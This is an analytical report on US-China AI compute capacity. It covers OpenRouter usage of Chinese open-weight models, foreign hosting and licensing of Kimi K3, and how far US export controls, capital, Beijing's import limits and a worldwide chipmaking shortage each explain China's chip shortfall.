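More AI workers add little if companies don't know what to do with them. Agents work best when they have direct access to a program's data. When they have to click through ordinary office software, they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*. A company with old software would have to replace it or accept slow agents, however many chips the country had.

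Demand may be especially weak in parts of China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidises their use of AI. Luong also cites a 2025 report that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were only 20 to 30 per cent utilised despite cheap electricity, though those centres may have the wrong chips for large models. Chips probably limited the use of coding agents more than demand did in 2026, when companies closed sign-ups, but this was not necessarily true of other office work.

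Extra workers may also do less valuable jobs. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that when the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people commission reviews they would never have paid $2,000 for. These extra reviews are useful, but most are worth far less than $2,000. If companies assign their first AI workers to the most valuable jobs, a country with five times as many AI workers gets less than five times the benefit.

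A government can also reserve agents for the work it considers most important. If China assigned 1 per cent of its 18 million AI workers to its armed forces, they would have 180,000. Even mass surveillance might not need many chips. A system that read 10,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people would need about 25,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of China's stock, if each processed 6,540 input tokens per second, the rate used earlier. This estimate leaves out the resources needed to act on what the system found.

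### Small models in industry

Luong mainly argues that China may benefit more from spreading modest AI models through its factories than from running large ones. A factory can adapt a free model to inspect its products, run it on cheap local hardware and use the resulting data to improve the model. China has more factories that could do this than any other country, and they would need few advanced chips. On this view, export controls restrict large models rather than the kind of AI that may benefit China most.

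Small models could also let a country run more AI workers on the same chips. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the subtasks in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. If three-quarters of the work, measured by cost, moved to models that were 20 times cheaper, the same chips could do about 3.5 times as much. American companies can use small models too, so this wouldn't change the ratio of American to Chinese AI workers. Small models would help China most if its companies soon had all the agents they could use, because America's extra chips would then be worth less.

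Kyle Chan of Brookings made a similar case to a US House committee in April 2026. He said America would have a decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But he argued that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. His examples included humanoid robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 of them in 2025.

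The evidence for this strategy is still thin. Luong's example, an AI inspection system in a Guangdong factory, saved about $140,000 a year, and 5,000 robots are very few for an economy of China's size. Chan acknowledged that American companies lead in self-driving cars, which are among the most advanced uses of AI in the physical world. Neither he nor Luong measured how much small models had added to China's output.

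Anthropic considers model quality most important, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and more effectively. But small models are a poor substitute for the coding agents that Chinese companies were rationing in 2026, so a chip shortage could hold back software development while factories adopted AI with little difficulty.

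## Accounting for Chinese models served by foreign companies

People abroad can use a Chinese open-weight model even when its developer has run out of chips, because foreign companies can download the model and run it on their own chips. Chinese AI therefore reaches far more people than China's chips could serve. But foreign hosting adds almost nothing to how much AI China can run, so an estimate of Chinese capacity should leave it out.

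### How a model reaches users without Chinese chips

A foreign host downloads the weights, loads them onto its own chips and sells tokens to its customers. The developer supplies no computing power and, under the most permissive licences, receives no money. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under one of these, the MIT licence, in September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), so a company that hosts the model owes DeepSeek no payment.

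Large American companies already sell Chinese models this way. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud added models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026) reported that the American host Baseten was offering K3 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that business customers could pay for it with money they had already committed to spend with OpenAI. Airbnb told Gordon that it ran its Chinese models only through approved American providers.

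### What OpenRouter's figures show

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, publishes weekly token counts and passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. The table uses counts from 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*, 宋's *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* (2026) and 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Ranked Chinese models | Most-used model |
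|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | 56.8 trillion | 28.1 trillion | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 7.2 trillion |
| 14 to 20 September | 129 trillion | 67.5 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 15.8 trillion |
| 23 to 29 November | 252 trillion | at least 152 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, 100 trillion |

The ranked Chinese models processed about half of the tokens in the first two weeks and at least 60 per cent in the last. V4.1-Flash-1017, an October update, grew especially fast. Its use tripled in five weeks from the 33.6 trillion tokens that Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported for the week ending 25 October.

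Chinese models held the top five places in mid-July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* listed models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Fortune's (2026) July list had Alibaba and Moonshot instead of Tencent and Zhipu, probably because the order changes from week to week. Xiaomi's leading model lost about half its traffic in one week at the end of the month.

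American companies' use of Chinese models has grown quickly too. Park reports that these models accounted for 4.5 per cent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and at least 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026. Figures from July vary. Gordon gives 57 per cent for one week that month, Park cites a peak of 46 per cent from an investigation CNBC published on 7 July, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63 per cent for the first week of the month. The figures may differ because the analysts classified companies differently, but they all show a steep rise.

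These shares do not show whose chips ran the models. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) listed DeepSeek as the only host. If that was still true in late November, two-fifths of OpenRouter's traffic that week ran on DeepSeek's own service rather than on foreign hosts.

DeepSeek could plausibly have served a hundred trillion tokens a week itself. That is 14.3 trillion a day, about 18 times what its fleet of 1,814 H800s processed on the day it described in early 2025. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, whereas V3 used 37 billion for both. Adjusting for this difference, DeepSeek would need roughly 7,000 to 14,000 H800s, or at most about half a per cent of the chips Chinese developers can use. This estimate ignores differences in caching and request length, but it suggests that a Chinese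 company can serve a small, efficient model to the world from its own chips, and that foreign hosts matter most for large models such as K3.

### Why OpenRouter is a poor sample

OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI use. In early August it processed about 8 trillion tokens a day, while Google alone had been processing 104 trillion a day in the spring. OpenRouter's late November rate of 36 trillion a day was still only 7 per cent of the broad count for China in June.

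One coding tool can process more of a particular model's tokens than all of OpenRouter. *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶* (吕, 2026) reported that OpenCode processed 8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek V4 Flash in one day, more than OpenRouter did in a week. Free trials accounted for 5 trillion of OpenCode's tokens.

The sums are also modest. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5 per cent. Together, these figures imply that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it.

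OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch easily, so they are more likely than other customers to choose a cheap one. Its counts also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Doubao and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or Amazon.

Token counts also favour models that write a lot. The testing company Artificial Analysis, cited by 宋, found that V4.1-Flash used about 89,000 output tokens per task, compared with 62,000 for the previous version. Its token count would therefore have risen by over 40 per cent even if customers had given it the same work.

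宋's headline says that Chinese models had 4.7 times as many tokens as American ones. That ratio covers only models ranked high enough to be named. The remaining models had 47 trillion tokens, more than a third of the week's total. If all of those models were American, the ratio would be 1.1.

### Who served Kimi K3

A developer that holds back its weights has to handle the launch surge with its own chips. Moonshot closed new K3 subscriptions eight days before it published the weights, when no other company could legally download the model and serve the customers Moonshot was turning away. It faced the same problem with K3.1 Pro in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed only Moonshot's two services on the day of release.

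Hosts could start serving K3 soon after its weights were released. The makers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, had prepared it for K3 in advance and released their code the same day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). By the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* was comparing 11 providers. Besides Moonshot, they included Amazon, Databricks, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI.

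The same tests give some evidence that K3 was easier to get from other companies than from Moonshot. Moonshot's service failed on 8.8 per cent of test requests because of errors, rate limits or timeouts, whereas eight of the ten other providers had a failure rate of zero. A chip shortage could explain this, but so could a software fault or Moonshot moving chips to the newer K3.1 Pro, which it had released by then.

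### Splitting K3's traffic between Moonshot and other hosts

An analyst can estimate how much of a model's use runs on its developer's chips by starting with OpenRouter's token shares and then adjusting for traffic that doesn't go through OpenRouter.

1. Find each service's share of tokens. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* lists 28 versions of the K3 service from 19 companies, some of which offer a standard and a fast version. The largest had 19.7 per cent of the tokens.
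2. Set an upper limit on the developer's share. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Ten services charged exactly that, and together they had 45 per cent of the tokens. The other 55 per cent went to services with different prices, nearly all of which presumably belonged to other companies.
3. Narrow the range. Several companies charge the same as Moonshot, so its true share must be well below 45 per cent. If it offered only one standard service, it had at most about 20 per cent.
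4. Repeat the measurement. A second snapshot of OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* shows 20 companies. Services at Moonshot's price had 28 per cent of the tokens, and the largest of them had 9 per cent.
5. Add the traffic outside OpenRouter. Moonshot's app, subscriptions and direct business customers mostly use its own service, so OpenRouter understates its share.

The last step can reverse the result. Suppose OpenRouter carries 10 per cent of all K3 tokens and sends 80 per cent of them to other hosts. If Moonshot serves 75 per cent of the remaining traffic directly, other hosts serve 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 25 = 30.5 per cent of the total. Most K3 use would then run on Moonshot's chips, even though other hosts served most of the K3 tokens on OpenRouter. The 10 and 75 per cent figures are invented, and Moonshot would have to publish its own token count before they could be replaced with real ones.

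An analyst should also check where each host gets its chips. A foreign company might serve K3 from a data centre in China, and Moonshot might run its own service partly on chips it rents abroad.

### The hardware K3 needs

Few customers can run K3 themselves instead of using a host, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 closely linked chips.

At $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year. The same money would buy about 75 billion output tokens at Moonshot's price, ignoring the cost of input. Only a company that expects to use more than that, or that can't let its data leave its own computers, has much reason to run the model itself.

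K3 is also hard to support in software. vLLM's developers had to make its unusual attention design work with 4-bit parameters, cached text, speculative decoding and separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces Amazon's published instructions for running K3 on its cloud, but a customer who follows them still has to rent the chips.

Anyone may download K3, but the model is so large that only companies with large clusters can offer it to the public, and most of those clusters are outside China.

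### What Moonshot's licence asks of hosts

Moonshot tightened its terms as its models became more popular. K2's licence only required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under K3's licence, a company that sells the model as a service and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Almost every cloud company that resells models is above that threshold. Companies can still run K3 for their own use without paying.

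In early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. The companies had not settled how to count tokens or whether Moonshot could see any of the data. Amazon was serving K3 by the autumn, so it had presumably reached an agreement with Moonshot.

A host can add its own conditions. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using Kimi models or their output to build a competing AI system. A customer who uses an open model through a host may therefore have less freedom than one who downloads it.

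Interconnected argues that the new licence also makes K3 easier for Washington to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has questioned whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because these might count as exempt "information". But a contract that pays Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, which the government could block through sanctions or Commerce Department rules on technology from foreign adversaries. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested blacklisting Moonshot.

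### Reach and capacity

*Reach* is how widely people use Chinese models, whoever runs them. *Capacity* is how much AI Chinese organisations can run for their own purposes. Suppose Moonshot can serve K3 to 100,000 people at once, and foreign hosts serve it to another 300,000. K3 then reaches 400,000 people, but Chinese capacity is enough for 100,000. If export controls halve Moonshot's chips and foreign hosts take on the customers it loses, K3 still reaches 400,000 people, but Chinese capacity falls to 50,000.

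| Possible benefit | Does China get it from foreign hosting? |
|---|---|
| Users and reputation | Yes, without using its own chips |
| Influence over standards | Some, though customers can switch models easily |
| Revenue | None under the MIT licence, and a minority share under the terms Moonshot wants |
| User data | Normally none |
| Agents under its control | No |
| Compute for research | Only if hosts take over work that used Chinese chips |

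Releasing models openly does help their developers' reputations. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 modified versions. Zhipu courts governments that want to run AI on their own hardware. It stressed the independence this gives them in June, days after American officials had briefly cut off some foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models.

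The popularity of Chinese models gives China less control over standards than it might seem to, because developers can replace one model with another on OpenRouter without rewriting their programs. Sacra notes that DeepSeek also made its own service compatible with OpenAI's. Customers who chose a Chinese model for its price can switch when a cheaper one appears.

China also can't direct what happens on a foreign host's chips. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights controls its capabilities without depending on the developer. The same reasoning applies to an American cloud company running K3. Moonshot can't order the K3 agents on that company's chips to work on its research or switch them off. If 1 million K3 agents were working for American companies, they would add to America's AI workforce.

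Graylin acknowledges that Chinese labs can't track in detail how people use models hosted elsewhere. The labs therefore lose data on which tasks succeed and where users give up, data that would help them improve the next model. A contract could restore some of it, so the terms on data access, still unsettled in Moonshot's talks, are important.

Foreign hosting can free some of Moonshot's chips for research if the host takes over customers Moonshot was already serving, but not if it takes customers Moonshot was turning away. Licence revenue adds compute only if Moonshot can find chips to buy or rent, which the controls make harder.

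Chinese users would gain capacity if they bought tokens from foreign hosts. Some may do so, but China restricts sending user data abroad, so many companies in China probably couldn't rely on these hosts.

### Whether foreign hosting defeats the controls

Graylin thinks export controls target the wrong contest because the advantage goes to whoever spreads AI most widely. He says cheap open models are becoming the default for many governments in poorer countries. He concludes that denying China chips can't offset this and that America should limit export controls mainly to military and other grave threats.

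Graylin's argument is convincing about the reach of Chinese models but much weaker about China's inference capacity, because most of the use he describes depends on chips that other countries own. He also accepts that controls on Chinese chipmakers have limited their capabilities in the short term.

Supporters of the controls can point out that foreign hosting fits Heim's argument, since a company with plenty of chips could serve most of its foreign customers itself and keep the revenue. Interconnected writes that Moonshot "almost surely needs other providers to meet demand". But companies with plenty of chips also publish models, and some customers would insist on an American host anyway, so foreign hosting doesn't prove a chip shortage.

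Foreign hosting could also weaken American labs, a more troubling possibility for supporters of the controls. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent on 31 July, as Chinese models were taking the top places on OpenRouter. Axios suggests that American labs may struggle to justify their prices and investment if cheaper open models can do most business work. The labs would then have less to spend on chips and research. Export controls can't prevent this, because the competing models run on chips that are already in America.

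*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats influence as a separate contest that needs its own policy. It recommends more support for American open models and a "recalibration" of export controls. This seems right with respect to influence, because a country that wants a Chinese model can get one no matter how few chips China has.

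Foreign hosting hardly matters to the military purpose that BIS gave for the controls in 2022. China's armed forces are unlikely to run sensitive work on an American cloud, and they can run the same weights on Chinese chips. Foreign hosting may even serve Lutnick's aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, since hosts abroad run Chinese models mostly on American chips.

If the US government barred American companies from hosting K3, fewer people would use it, but China would have the same number of chips. Some of those companies' customers would probably switch to Moonshot's own service, which would worsen its chip shortage.

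## Separating the effect of controls from other causes of shortage

US export controls probably caused much of the shortage at China's largest technology companies, which had money for chips in 2026 but could not find enough to buy. The controls explain less of the gap between the two countries, because even without the controls, American companies would outspend Chinese ones about eight to one. Chinese companies also faced a worldwide shortage of chipmaking capacity, their own government's limits on buying Nvidia chips, and demand that exceeded forecasts.

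### Less capital

The spending gap is large enough to leave China with far less computing power under any export policy. The figures for planned American spending come from Brookings, those for Alibaba and Tencent from BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), and the one for ByteDance from Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

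| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, planned | $650 billion |
| ByteDance | 2026, planned | $30 billion |
| Alibaba | Year to March 2026 | about $19 billion |
| Tencent | Second quarter of 2026 | about $8 billion |

If Tencent kept spending at its second-quarter rate for a year, the three Chinese companies together would spend about $80 billion, an eighth of the American total.

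However, a company with a small budget need not turn away customers if it can borrow to serve them. ByteDance earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that banks were willing to lend more than ByteDance had first planned to borrow, so capital was probably not its tightest constraint.

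Start-ups have less money to spend. Zhipu began raising $5 billion in 2026, according to iFeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), and a company whose costs exceed its revenue depends on investors to keep funding it. But start-ups mostly rent chips, so they would also benefit if the big cloud companies could buy more.

Capital is not fully separate from the controls either, because a company has no reason to budget for chips it cannot buy.

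### A worldwide shortage

Chipmakers everywhere ran short of capacity in 2026. IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory makers had far more orders than they could fill, and that some customers offered twice the usual price. TSMC is building three factories for its 3-nanometre process, but Caixin reports that they will start production only in 2027 and 2028.

Chinese buyers paid more as a result. According to BOFIT, the value of China's imports of chips of all kinds rose 58 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume of integrated circuits rose about 8 per cent. ByteDance raised its spending plan by a quarter partly because memory had become more expensive, so some of the increase bought no extra computing power.

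American companies faced the same shortage, so it can't explain why Chinese companies turned away more customers. But the shortage does limit how much China would gain if the controls ended, since its companies would have to wait for chips too.

Demand also grew faster than companies had planned for. Caixin cites an estimate that weekly token use on OpenRouter in April was seven to eight times the level a year earlier. Companies order chips months ahead, so growth that fast would have caused some rationing in China even with free trade.

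### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

In the first half of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. It had already discouraged companies from buying the weaker H20 in 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the US government licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records were marked "Approved, not shipped". ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) gives a total of 272,000 as of May, so the two counts may cover different chips.

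In July a US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Beijing was then preparing to let companies buy a limited number, perhaps under 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) says Chinese officials wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and worried about cybersecurity, but soaring demand had helped change their minds.

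Even then, companies could not use the chips freely. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

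Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them even though Washington still allowed it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 3 per cent of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count. If Chinese companies had received all 879,000 licensed chips, they would have gained roughly 30 per cent.

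Graylin's conclusion that China is slowing down its own AI labs is fair for the H200, but the US still banned the newer Blackwell chips that Chinese companies would have preferred. China's caution about buying H200s is also partly a response to the controls. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a widespread worry in China that the US could cut off the supply of H200s at any time once China relied on them. However, China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so it might have limited imports even without the controls.

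### Controls on tools and memory

Chinese factories can't make equivalents of the banned chips, largely because of separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory. If they could, the ban on chip sales would matter much less. Miller argues in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the controls on machines and memory have had a clearer effect than the ban.

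Miller's main example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This may be too generous to SMIC, since Samsung and Intel have the same machines and have still struggled to match TSMC.

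Without EUV, SMIC has to print each layer in several passes on older machines, which ruins more chips. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

For now, the controls on memory limit Huawei more than the controls on chipmaking machines, but that should change. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. By 2028, Huawei would gain less from more memory than from better chips, which require better chipmaking machines.

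Most of the shortage comes from having the chip controls and the tool and memory controls together, so an analyst can't give each set its own share. Chinese companies could buy from a much stronger SMIC if only the chip controls existed, and from Nvidia if only the tool and memory controls did.

Lifting US controls on chips would increase China's supply sooner than lifting those on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia could deliver chips within months, but SMIC would need years to install EUV machines and learn to use them.

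Chinese chip supply has other limits. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Chinese chip companies are scrambling for packaging substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030.

### What Chinese companies could have bought

One rough way to estimate the effect of the chip controls is to calculate how many more chips ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could have bought in one year with their actual budgets if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them any chip. This counterfactual leaves the tool and memory controls in place.

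1. The three companies spend about $80 billion a year. They don't publish how much goes on AI chips rather than buildings, power and other equipment, so the low case assumes 40 per cent and the high case 70 per cent.
2. Some of that money already buys chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. Huawei made about half of China's domestic AI chip sales in 2025, according to figures Brookings cites, so the domestic total would be about $24 billion. Adding Nvidia's $2.4 billion gives about $26 billion.
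3. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, or $430 billion a year. Dividing this by the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 gives about $19,000 per H100e, including networking equipment. The low case adds 50 per cent because Chinese orders might have to outbid others.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI chips | $32 billion | $56 billion |
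| Already spent | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| Left to spend | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| Price per H100e | $28,500 | $19,000 |
| Extra chips | 210,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e |

The extra chips would add between 8 and 57 per cent to the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese developers can use. If half of the existing stock is used to serve users and all the new chips were also used for that, serving capacity would rise by 15 per cent in the low case and more than double in the high case. The high case would require only about 7 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so the worldwide shortage would not rule it out.

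The range is wide, and some of the errors are in opposite directions. Other Chinese buyers take some of the $26 billion of chips, so the three companies probably have more left to spend than the table shows. But the three companies also spend part of their budgets on data centres abroad, which the calculation ignores. Without the controls, budgets would probably have been larger, and companies would also have bought more in earlier years. If Beijing had still capped imports at 200,000 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e, the high case would fall to 500,000 H100e, cancelling much of the gain.

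The high case seems closer to the truth for the biggest companies, because they have money for chips and are looking for places to spend it. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, although their production capacity is limited.

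Some published scenarios give the controls a much larger effect. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025) estimates that America would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. In the paper's most aggressive scenario, China would gain slightly more than America. That would require Chinese companies to spend about as much as American ones, and their 2026 budgets are far below that.

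### Comparing training with use

The researcher Erich Grunewald estimated in early 2026 that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central estimate would be enough for about six simultaneous training runs on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Each run would therefore need about 53,000 B300s, equivalent to 130,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of the stock in ChinaTalk's count.

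A country in China's position can train a model like Grok 4 and still be unable to offer it as widely as an American company could, because the gap in total capacity is far larger than any shortage of chips for a training run of that size. America has about five times as much computing power as Chinese developers can use. One campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold almost as many B300-equivalents as Grunewald expected all of China to acquire in a year.

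Grunewald expected H200s to make up about 60 per cent of the total, but only about a fifth of those H200s had arrived when Nvidia stopped shipping. If the other sources are unchanged, the total falls to about 160,000 B300-equivalents, enough for three runs. Using Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output, which is more than four times Grunewald's, would raise the total to about 430,000, enough for eight runs.

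The type of chip matters more for training than for inference, because Chinese labs rarely train large models on Huawei chips. Counting only the H200s and an upper estimate for smuggled chips, China's new supply in 2026 is about 80,000 B300-equivalents, enough for one and a half training runs. Labs can also use older Nvidia chips and rented ones, but several companies have to share them. Huawei chips can serve users, so a country that replaces Nvidia chips with them may lose training capacity faster than inference capacity.

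### The case that training is still constrained

Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing let in H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", which suggests that Chinese officials thought training was short of chips. Companies also had to justify each purchase, and training a new model may have been a better justification than shortening users' queues.

The largest training runs keep growing too. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's would need about 1.3 million H100e, nearly half of what Chinese developers can use now. China's stock will also grow, but the first premise of Heim's argument holds only if it grows about as fast as the largest runs. IFP estimated that if Chinese labs could buy B30As, they could build training clusters that match American ones for about 20 per cent more. That implies that the ban on Blackwell chips limits them more than price does.

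How far Chinese models lag behind American ones is harder to interpret. Graylin puts the lag at two to three months, while BOFIT cites an Epoch AI estimate of about seven. Either lag could come from a shortage of training compute, a shortage of experiments, or a strategy of following others. A short lag also doesn't prove that training is unconstrained, because Chinese labs might have caught up completely without the controls.

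The trend in the gap between American and Chinese models is more informative. In mid-2025 Miller thought the gap might widen over the next year or two as American companies built much larger clusters, though the record up to then pointed the other way. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind. If the controls had tightly limited final training runs, the gap should have widened by now, unless distillation hid the effect. The larger loss so far is therefore more likely to have been in the use of models than in their training, but the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests that this may change.

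### Observations that would separate the causes

Each cause of the shortage should leave different traces in the market.

| Main cause | Expected observation |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | Rents for the same chip rise more in China than abroad |
| Lack of capital | Rationing ends soon after a company raises money |
| Worldwide shortage | Rents rise about equally in China and abroad |
| Beijing's limits | Rationing eases when Beijing approves more imports under unchanged American rules |
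| A surge in demand | Rationing ends without new chips |

The difference in rents between the two countries is the most useful of these because it excludes causes of shortage that affect both. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour in Singapore and $5 in Shanghai, for example, the worldwide shortage would explain the $3 but not the extra $2. Beijing's own limits could also contribute to the difference, so an analyst would need to check whether the difference changed when Washington or Beijing changed its rules.

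The H200 deliveries of August to October 2026 were a poor test of whether a shortage of chips was limiting use. They added only about 3 per cent to China's computing power, and many of the chips went to a city that could not run them. The first ones went to ByteDance and Tencent, but the companies limiting users that autumn were Moonshot and DeepSeek. A better test would be to deliver several hundred thousand chips to the mainland and compare the companies that received them with those that did not. If the recipients lifted their limits on users while their models improved at the same pace as before, a shortage of chips had been limiting use. If they kept the limits and released larger models sooner, training or experiments had been short of chips too.

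The restrictions of November 2026 will provide a test in the other direction, because some access may end around February 2027, when the 90-day grace period for existing data centres runs out. Moonshot depends heavily on overseas computing, while DeepSeek runs part of its service on Huawei chips in China. If Moonshot's service deteriorates much more than DeepSeek's but its next model, K4, arrives on time, Moonshot has cut the computing it uses to serve users. If K4 is late and subscribers notice little change, it has cut the computing it uses for development. Moonshot could also cut both, and then only its own records of chip use would show which cut was larger.
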